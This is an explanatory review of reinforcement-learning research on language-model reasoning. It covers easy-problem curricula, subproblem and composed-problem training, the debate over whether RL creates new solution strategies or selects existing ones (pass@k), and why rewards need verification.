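- Suppose a fixed share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of links from the end, and the rest start far away. The model then learns to follow the chain with a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step, in a training time proportional to at most n²/(cε²). This holds for test problems with any starting point, including ones it never met in training.
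- Suppose instead that every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The probabilities of the model's possible rollouts then remain almost the same as before training, for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The proofs assume that the model starts with a slight preference for going forwards over backwards, and that training follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples. The gap between very easy and very hard problems in the first theorem probably only simplifies the proof. Problems of intermediate difficulty did no harm in experiments.

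An inefficient method can receive the same reward as an efficient one. For example, a model that mostly steps backwards but rarely leaves its chain will still reach the correct end eventually. Under the conditions of the first theorem, however, training leads the model to follow the chain directly.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained language models on a more varied task, rewarding the final answer and its format. Each problem is a set of equations that define variables in terms of one another, and the model must find the value of one variable. A problem's difficulty depends on how much reasoning it requires. The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without special preparation for the task, and a model they had pretrained on worked solutions to simpler versions of it. The table gives each model's accuracy on the hardest problems, at difficulty 15 for Qwen and 20 for the other model.

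| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (%) | Specially pretrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Even mixture of all levels | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Even mixture that stops at level 10 (Qwen) or 17 | 91.6 | 78.7 |

Qwen did much better on the hardest problems after practising only on easier ones than after practising only on the hardest. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, since progress on the hardest problems had levelled off. The variety of the mixture doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of hardest problems the same in another comparison, including simple problems still helped substantially. But training only on very simple problems also failed.

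These results agree with the theory's claim that easy problems help, but they don't test the exponential delay, because a model that solves half of the hardest problems still gets frequent rewards.

### Splitting hard problems into parts

A program can generate easy versions of the chain and the star at will. Hard competition problems usually have no such versions, but they may have written solutions with intermediate results that a verifier could check. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses these solutions in a method called Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL).

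Another language model reads the reference solution and writes four questions of increasing difficulty, each with an answer that a program can check. The last question is the original problem. The model in training sees all four at once and answers them in order in a single rollout. It earns credit only for correct answers before its first mistake. If it gets only the third question wrong, the fourth answer doesn't count, since the model may have reached it by a shortcut.

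SCRL then applies GRPO's formula to each part separately and gives the resulting advantage only to the tokens of that part's answer. Suppose that, of four rollouts, two get the first two parts right, one gets only the first part right, and one gets nothing right. On the first part, three are right and one is wrong, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. On the second, two are right and two are wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The last two parts give no signal because no rollout gets them right. With ordinary GRPO, which looks only at the answer to the original problem, the model would learn nothing from these rollouts. SCRL uses the four-part version for half the rollouts on each problem and the original for the other half, because the model will face problems without the parts at test time.

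Jiang and colleagues proved that a measure of GRPO's weakest learning signal shrinks towards zero as the model's chance of solving a problem does. For the four-part version, the same measure stays above a fixed level if the model solves the earlier parts at moderate rates. That level is proportional to the chance of a mixed group, as in the arithmetic at the start of this section. But the theorem is about the four-part version, so it doesn't guarantee that the model gets better at the original problem.

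The researchers trained on 1,024 hard problems and tested on seven sets of mathematics problems. SCRL produced higher average scores than GRPO: 35.0% versus 30.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.3% versus 36.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base, and 16.4% versus 15.7% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. SCRL did not always do best, however. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 13.1% with SCRL but 20.0% after SFT.

Further runs on the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that grading the parts was not the main source of the gain. These scores are averages over five of the tests:

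| Training method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original 1,024 problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2 |
| GRPO on 4,096 subproblems as separate questions | 41.7 |
| Four-part problems, every correct part earns credit | 41.9 |
| Four-part problems, only the last answer earns credit | 43.9 |
| Full SCRL | 44.2 |

Laying out the parts while rewarding only the last answer produced 3.6 of the 3.9 points. Grading the parts without the rule about unbroken runs was worse than not grading them. The parts may help mostly by guiding the model through the problem, so that it reaches a correct final answer more often.

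SCRL needs a reference solution for every problem and a model that can turn it into questions. That model need not be strong, because it doesn't have to solve the problem. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the questions instead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the average was 43.0%, still 2.7 points above GRPO. But a badly written question can hurt training, because if the model being trained fails it, that model gets no credit for any later questions.

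A developer without a reference solution can ask a model to invent easier versions of a problem, but these may be no easier or have little to do with the original. *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for derivatives by using the rules of calculus to split each problem repeatedly into parts. For example, differentiating sin(cos(x²)) with the chain rule requires the derivative of cos(x²), which requires the derivative of x². Software can confirm that each part is simpler than the problem it came from, that its answer appears within that problem's answer, and that a rule of calculus connects the two. A language model also proposed parts, and 21.6% of them did not meet this standard. Models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters trained on the verified parts, starting with the simplest, and accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 32% to 68%.

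Qasim and colleagues' method doesn't need reference solutions or a stronger model, but it does need formal rules for splitting a problem, which few subjects have. Their standard may also be too strict for other subjects, where a part can teach something useful even if its answer doesn't appear in the final answer.

For agents, the environment can take the place of a reference solution. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), one model explores a simulated household, laboratory or set of apps and marks each subtask it completes. The system records how the subtask changed the environment, and another model must later produce the same change. Every subtask is achievable because a model has already done it. The exploring model earns a bonus only for distinct subtasks, and the system treats two as duplicates if they have the same effect and similar descriptions. The method requires an environment that can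 be reset and whose changes a program can compare.

Separate rewards for subtasks don't help on every problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and 9.8 points on FrozenLake, a navigation game. The subtasks in both differ greatly from one another. On two research and question-answering tasks with more uniform subtasks, the difference could have been due to chance.

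### Joining solved problems together

As a model improves, problems that are too easy become more common than ones that are too hard. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Within 50 training steps, the model was getting all eight right on more than half of the problems. That share later settled at around 75%, leaving about 3,000 problems to learn from. The model failed all eight attempts on only about 5% of the problems.

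Composition-RL makes new problems by joining old ones. One original problem asks for the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. Another asks the model to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9).

The joined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 in (5p + 1) with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model must find X = 7 and Y = 1 before simplifying the expression to 16p − 31. The verifier still checks only the last answer, but that answer depends on the first one. Only 0.43% of the rollouts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value of X.

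Suppose a model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, independently. A group of eight rollouts will contain both correct and incorrect answers 34% of the time for either problem alone, and 56% of the time when the two are joined into one problem that requires solving both. Joining easy problems therefore restores some of the signal they had lost.

Xu and colleagues compared training on joined problems with GRPO on the original problems, using the same number of updates and problems. Joined problems raised the average score on six tests in mathematics and other subjects from 28.1% to 30.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 40.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points, but with ordinary GRPO it scored lower than the 14-billion-parameter model, so a weak baseline probably explains part of that gain.

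The link between the problems was essential. When the researchers put the same pairs in one prompt without connecting them, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.8%, worse than with the original problems. When they told the model the value of X, it scored 28.0%, no better than with ordinary training.

Training on chains of three problems gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on pairs. Chains worked better as the last stage of training. A model trained first on single problems, then on a larger set of pairs, and finally on chains of three reached 36.4%, although some of that gain may come from the longer training.

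Composition-RL needs numbers that a language model can link and answers that a program can check, but no solutions or new problems. It can make a chain longer, but it can't add an idea that none of the original problems contained.

### Practising the parts or the whole

If a long problem consists of familiar operations, a developer might train the model on each operation separately, because it succeeds often and its answers are easy to check. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that this often fails. They used tasks on data structures, which are ways of organising data in a program. An atomic task has one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task adds more operations, such as then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting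 5 at position 1, to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, using GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and the same number of training steps for both. The training tasks had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test tasks had lengths up to 30. Atomic training often improved performance on atomic tasks but helped little on compound ones. Compound training substantially improved performance on compound tasks and did about as well as atomic training on atomic ones.

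The gap grew as the combinations became more complex. It was smallest when the model repeated a single kind of operation, wider when insertions and deletions alternated, and widest for a tree whose branches the model had to build separately and then merge. On the tree problems, both copies handled single operations almost perfectly, but the performance of the copy with atomic training soon fell to nearly zero as the trees grew. The copy with compound training did much better, though its performance also declined sharply with length.

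Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over a long task. Compound tasks also create situations that atomic practice rarely includes, such as carrying a half-finished result from one kind of operation to another, and the error rate there may be much higher. He, Li and colleagues express both effects in one bound:

chance of failure ≤ C × (error rate on atomic practice).

C is at least the number of operations, and it grows when the long task often leads to situations that were rare during practice. Success on whole tasks can also guarantee some competence at the parts. If a mistake in the first operation always spoils the final answer, the error rate on that operation can't exceed the failure rate on the whole task.

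The comparison somewhat favours compound training because each compound problem contains several operations, which gives the model more practice in the same number of training steps. A small test on function calling, where a model turns a request into commands for software, showed the same pattern. Training on single calls didn't carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on multiple calls helped with both kinds of request.

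SCRL and the mixtures of easy problems avoid this difficulty because they require the model to combine operations as well as perform them separately. In SCRL, the model works through the parts and then the original problem in one rollout. When Jiang and colleagues used the parts as separate questions instead, the gain over GRPO fell from 3.9 points to 1.4. In the star puzzle, a useful easy problem was a small version of the whole task, with enough branches and nodes to require a real search.

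Whole problems are useful for training only if the model sometimes solves them. The compound tasks in training had at most ten operations. The model must have completed some of them early on, because a right-or-wrong reward could not have improved it otherwise. On the ten-branch star, the model learned nothing when it practiced only the whole problem.

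## Does the training create new ways of solving problems, or select old ones?

RL can reinforce only what appears in a model's own rollouts, so researchers disagree about how far it can take a model beyond its starting abilities. Some think RL selects solutions that the base model already finds on some attempts and makes them more frequent. Others think it also creates new solutions by combining familiar operations into procedures that the base model would almost never have written.

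A language model gives nearly every possible text a tiny probability, so in the strictest sense nearly every solution is already in the base model. Researchers can instead test whether the base model finds a solution within a practical number of attempts, usually with a measure called pass@k.

### One attempt or many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

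If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Suppose a base model has this 1% chance on every problem in a test, and that after RL it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 16 | 15 | 80 |
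| 64 | 47 | 80 |
| 128 | 72 | 80 |
| 256 | 92 | 80 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a correct answer the first time. But the base model overtakes it at 161 attempts, because it can still solve the problems that the trained model no longer can. This could happen if one method works on 80% of the practice problems, another works on the other 20%, and training leads the model to always use the first. Pass@1 therefore measures a model's reliability, while pass@k with a large k measures the range of problems it can solve.

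Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing when they compared real models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given more, in mathematics usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two models with especially strong training recipes started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME but still fell behind as attempts increased. As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

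Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that RLVR made those solutions more likely to be sampled and others less likely. By contrast, distilled models, which were trained on a stronger teacher's solutions, often solved problems that their base models could not, even with many attempts.

### Lucky answers

A model that gets many attempts is also more likely to be right by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

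Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such successes should not count. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. With a small DeepSeek model judging the reasoning, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR scored higher than the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The proof doesn't settle the dispute, since sound reasoning could become more common through selection alone.

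Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions to the hardest problems the models could solve, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On the 2024 AIME, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The trained models did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Luck explains few of the base models' successes in this sample, but seven AIME problems are too few to be conclusive. Wen and colleagues covered many more solutions but relied on an automatic judge, whose occasional mistakes also add up over a thousand attempts.

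Programming should give a cleaner comparison, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the untrained models overtook the trained ones in programming too. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems.

More recent measurements suggest that the loss of range is small. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with ordinary RLVR and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. On average, pass@256 fell by 0.5 points from the starting models. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics seems to leave a model's range nearly unchanged, with small gains or losses depending on the model and the test.

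### Habits the model already has

If RL mainly selects existing methods, two models of similar ability could respond very differently to the same training, depending on what they tend to write beforehand. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Park and colleagues also used. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similar low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

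The researchers looked for four habits in the models' traces:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers

Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After RL, this version of Llama matched Qwen. When the fine-tuning examples had an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder text, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not cause the improvement.

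Llama improved just as much after fine-tuning on example solutions that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. It needed a way of searching, and RL could then use the reward to make the search succeed.

Dividing the problem turned out to be one of the less important habits. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer. Each of these two survived when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Planning may not help much in Countdown, since a model can do well by trying combinations and rejecting the ones that miss the target. In this experiment, 250 steps of RL were not enough for Llama to develop the habits, but that doesn't show that the model could never develop them through RL.

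### Choosing between two strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled the model's repertoire more tightly. Its problems use arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. In one kind of problem, the model calculates a result. For example, it starts from 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4, which gives 10, then 9, then 3. In the other kind, it finds an unknown starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to that number gives 3, the model can subtract 1 to get 2, then subtract 3 to get −1, which is equivalent to 10.

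A model can solve either kind of problem forwards or backwards, but the mismatched direction is awkward because it requires setting up and solving an equation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained each copy with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

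| Strategies in the SFT examples | Kind of problem | After SFT (%) | After RL on 2–5 operations (%) | After RL on 6–9 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Calculate a result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Find the unknown | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Calculate a result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Find the unknown | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Calculate a result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
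| Both | Find the unknown | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

With only one strategy, the models levelled off at 50% to 60% overall. On the mismatched problems they did barely better than guessing (one in 11, or 9%). The model with both strategies reached more than 95%. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to use forward reasoning for calculating a result and backward reasoning for finding an unknown. Training kept both strategies, rather than discarding one as in the invented example above, because the model could predict from the problem which one would work.

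RL also improved how well models used a strategy. Accuracy with backward reasoning rose from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited it, but only when the RL problems were harder than those in the SFT examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore distinguish strategy selection from strategy improvement. They never saw a model invent a strategy missing from its examples. They note that selection could also explain why R1-Zero backtracked more and more during training. They also cite work in which even rewards unrelated to correctness amplified habits from pretraining.

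However, the single-strategy models may have had an unusually narrow range of methods. A model trained on a large part of the web has already seen examples of undoing an operation, but twenty passes over examples of one strategy may have made the other so rare that it never appeared in groups of eight rollouts.

### Putting familiar functions together

The strongest case that training creates new ways of solving problems comes from tasks in which the model knows every part of a solution but has not practised combining them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026 conference) used 25 functions that transform strings of text. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aabbc" becomes "abc", and func_15 puts marks around each letter. The names are uninformative, so a model that has not studied the functions cannot work out what they do.

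Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed. They then used RL to train it to predict the result of nested functions, such as func_15(func_16("aabbc")), rewarding only correct final answers. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the RL problems.

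When RL covered only single functions, the model scored about 90% on those but below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three or more. This agrees with what He and colleagues found for operations on data structures. When RL covered pairs, accuracy rose to 64% on new pairs. It also rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though neither length had appeared in training.

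When Yuan and colleagues used next-word training on the same pairs, through repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, the model reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. One probable reason is that this method also trains the model to copy steps that succeeded by chance, as Abdulsalam and colleagues found.

With many attempts, the results on the harder problems looked like the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On single functions and pairs, the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On chains of five, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so there was little need for RL to teach new ones.

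Arithmetic can explain a lead that grows with the length of the chain. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution on average once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. The model could already make each of the ten choices before this practice, but it almost never made all ten in the same attempt.

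The skill also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the puzzle's basic arithmetic, then used RL to train it to combine string functions, without any Countdown puzzles. The model solved 35% of puzzles with three numbers, compared with 17% before RL and 20% after RL on single functions. With four numbers, it solved about 6%, while the other two versions solved almost none. A model trained to combine string functions without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

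Before RL on pairs, more than half of the responses to chains of three functions ignored the nesting and dealt with just one function. Afterwards this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes within a single function. But the first stage of training may have caused the error by teaching the model to apply one function and stop. Llama could presumably follow nested instructions before that, since they are common in code, so RL may partly have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed.

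### Shortcuts in a controlled language

The letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues avoids this doubt because they generated all of the model's pretraining data, which contained only single rewrites. During RL, the model was limited to 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single rewrites than would fit, so the model had to take shortcuts to solve them.

One kind of shortcut merges consecutive rewrites. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Another kind carries out two independent rewrites at once. Early successes during RL consisted mostly of single rewrites. Merged rewrites became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single ones. By the end of training, the model mostly reused merged rewrites it had found earlier.

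Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a conference version of the study listed for ICML 2026, concludes that RL builds the base model's "weak procedural ingredients" into reliable strategies.

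The follow-up with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits tested whether such shortcuts are more than memorised strings. After SFT on removing single gates, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing difficulty levels, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut.

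One shortcut replaces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. No example showed this shortcut and no training problem required it, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits. The model had learned related shortcuts in which part of a circuit also reduces to a constant, and it had evidently learned something more general than those cases.

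These results are hard to describe as selection among complete solutions that the base model already produced. Still, every problem had a solution made of basic steps, but it was too long for the token limit, so RL did not have to supply a missing idea. It taught the models a faster method when the slow one earned no reward.

### Can RL learn to combine skills without seeing an example?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to teach composition, and they describe their result as "in tension" with the string-function experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They chained several of their arithmetic problems together, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. One model saw two-part chains during SFT, and RL then improved it substantially on chains of three to five parts. Another model saw only separate problems during SFT. It could do the individual parts, but RL on the same chains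 brought no improvement.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, agree with Yuan and colleagues. They invented biographies and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, and others required facts given in the prompt. The combined task needed both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor, where the prompt named the editor and the model had to recall the partner.

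A model fine-tuned directly on the combined task scored 90% on familiar types of question but only 18% on questions about kinds of relationship it had not practised. It gained little from RL, and its pre-RL version caught up by 32 attempts. A model fine-tuned on the two separate skills started lower but gained much more from RL on the combined task, and it still outperformed its pre-RL version at 512 attempts. Like the model fine-tuned on the combined task, models with only one of the two skills did not generalise well.

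These skills were less separate than the title suggests. Practice on each skill already included questions that linked two to five facts, so the model had learned to follow chains. It also scored between 24% and 35% on the combined task before any RL. The experiment shows that RL can connect two practised skills when the model already sometimes connects them by itself, but not that RL can do this without any such starting ability.

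### Having the parts and finding the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that the two camps have been studying models in different starting conditions. Qu distinguishes two measurements to make before RL. One is whether the model can carry out each part of the solution when told what to do. The other is whether it ever produces a whole solution within the number of attempts that training allows. Together they give three regimes:

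- **Amplification:** the model has the parts and sometimes produces whole solutions. RL makes those solutions more common, as in the results of Yue and colleagues.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the parts but rarely or never puts them together. RL can teach the combination if a success occasionally turns up. Otherwise the model needs examples, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps.
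- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks some of the parts, and probably needs further supervised training before RL can help.

To test the idea, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Three small models received different SFT examples and then the same GRPO training on sequences of two to four operations that included both F and G. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved on the first attempt, before and after RL.

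| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

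Knowing each operation was not enough to solve mixed problems. After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts. RL then did not help the two Qwen models. A hundred mixed examples were enough to start the learning.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it also solved none of the test problems before RL but reached 47.6% afterward. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved six out of 2,000 before RL, with 64 attempts at each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 rollouts, but it was apparently enough for RL to build on. It also shows how hard it is to distinguish a model that rarely finds a solution from one that never does.

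The experiment gives much weaker support to the other measurement. Models that had practised F and then seen 300 mixed sequences almost always failed to perform G on its own. But they used G correctly within some sequences, and RL improved the models. Qu accepts that the results don't show that testing the parts adds anything to predictions based on how often models produce whole solutions.

Cheng and colleagues have evidence that training can create new ways of solving problems. They fine-tuned some models on 10% or 20% of the combined-task data and others on the separate skills. Both groups had about the same accuracy before RL, but RL improved the models trained on separate skills much more. If only the starting rate of complete solutions mattered, the gains should have been similar. A model that already succeeds on a quarter of the questions should belong in the amplification regime,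 but the large gains at 512 attempts don't fit neatly there. The average may combine questions the model often solved with questions it never solved, so researchers have to measure success problem by problem.

The proposal may resolve the conflict over composition. It fits the experiment by Yuan and colleagues well. Their model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL on pairs had successes to reinforce, and longer chains could build on those. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts, some with two operations per part. A model that had never seen a chain would find complete solutions to these much less often.

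However, the final answer to a chain is one of only 11 symbols, so a model that guessed would be right 9% of the time. 53% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers, and its pass@64 would be above 99%. So this experiment probably did produce rewards, but they may have been frequent and nearly useless, as with parities. Qu avoided the problem by rewarding only sequences in which every intermediate state was correct. For tasks with few possible answers, the useful measurement is how often the model reaches the answer by sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues made the same correction to pass@k.

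Qu's account therefore plausibly explains the conflict, but it is untested. A direct test would start with the model from Krishnamurthy and colleagues that had never seen a chain, count how many chains it solves soundly, and then train it on two-part problems before longer ones. If the model regularly produced sound solutions but still learned nothing, something other than the rarity of those solutions would have to explain the failure.

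### Problems that need a different idea

Merging rewrites and nesting functions both extend methods the model already has, but some problems can't be solved with a familiar method. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of mathematical reasoning that separates three kinds of generalisation: harder versions of a familiar problem, combinations of skills practised separately, and problems that look familiar but need a different approach.

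In one example of the last kind, the model practises on cubic equations that it can solve by trying fractions built from the divisors of the first and last coefficients. It then faces

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

where no such fraction works. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵, and it leads to x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Practice with fractions gives no hint of the substitution.

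Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. Accuracy on harder versions of familiar problems rose by 53 percentage points in logic puzzles and 8 in geometry. The trained models seldom combined skills they had learned separately. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training didn't reward combining skills, and neither did their own runs on single functions, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

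On problems that needed a different approach, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, which involved the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had done unusually well, and RL lowered its accuracy. Practising a method that works can apparently make a model less likely to try another. The result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model with a small training set, so it is weak evidence about what much larger models and longer training can achieve.

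*RL Grokking Recipe*, the study that used partial credit on programming tasks, had more hopeful results. The strategy its model found carried over to related tasks and new combinations of skills, but this model too remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

When a model never finds the necessary idea, a developer can supply it. Cai and colleagues had each model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to identify those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the model learned from them through SFT before a round of GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across the five models. The new ideas presumably came from the teacher, and RL made them reliable. The tests checked only final answers, so some successes may have been luck, but the models trained with ordinary RLVR had just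 as many attempts and their pass@256 did not improve.

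## Why must the rewarded outcome be verified?

RL makes any behavior that earns a reward more common, including mistakes. A verifier guards against this by basing the reward on a fact about each attempt, such as whether its program passes the tests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example solutions without checking whether its answers are correct, so it can't credit a correct solution that differs from the example. People and reward models can score new solutions, but their scores reflect how convincing an answer looks, so a fluent wrong derivation can score higher than a clumsy correct one. A verifier can also score new solutions, and the fluency of the explanation doesn't affect its result.

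### Correctness as a filter

An early method, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), uses known answers to select training examples from a model's own writing. After seeing a few worked examples, the model writes a solution to every question, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer. For the questions it gets wrong, they give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on both sets and repeat the process. As *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out, nobody has to supply correct reasoning for these questions, only the answers.

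The filter works only if the model already produces some good solutions. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin to improve this way, even on arithmetic. The filter also works badly when guesses are often right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 80. About 40 guesses will be right, so two-thirds of the 60 solutions that pass the filter will contain poor reasoning. If the answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, probably none of the 80 guesses would pass.

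### A small error rate on hard problems

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. That rate can be very different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is what matters for a filter like STaR's.

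Suppose a model is right on 2% of its attempts at hard problems, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The checker accepts the 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so 49 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 71%, are wrong. The same checker does much less harm on easier problems:

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | The same, if it accepts 0.5% |
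|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

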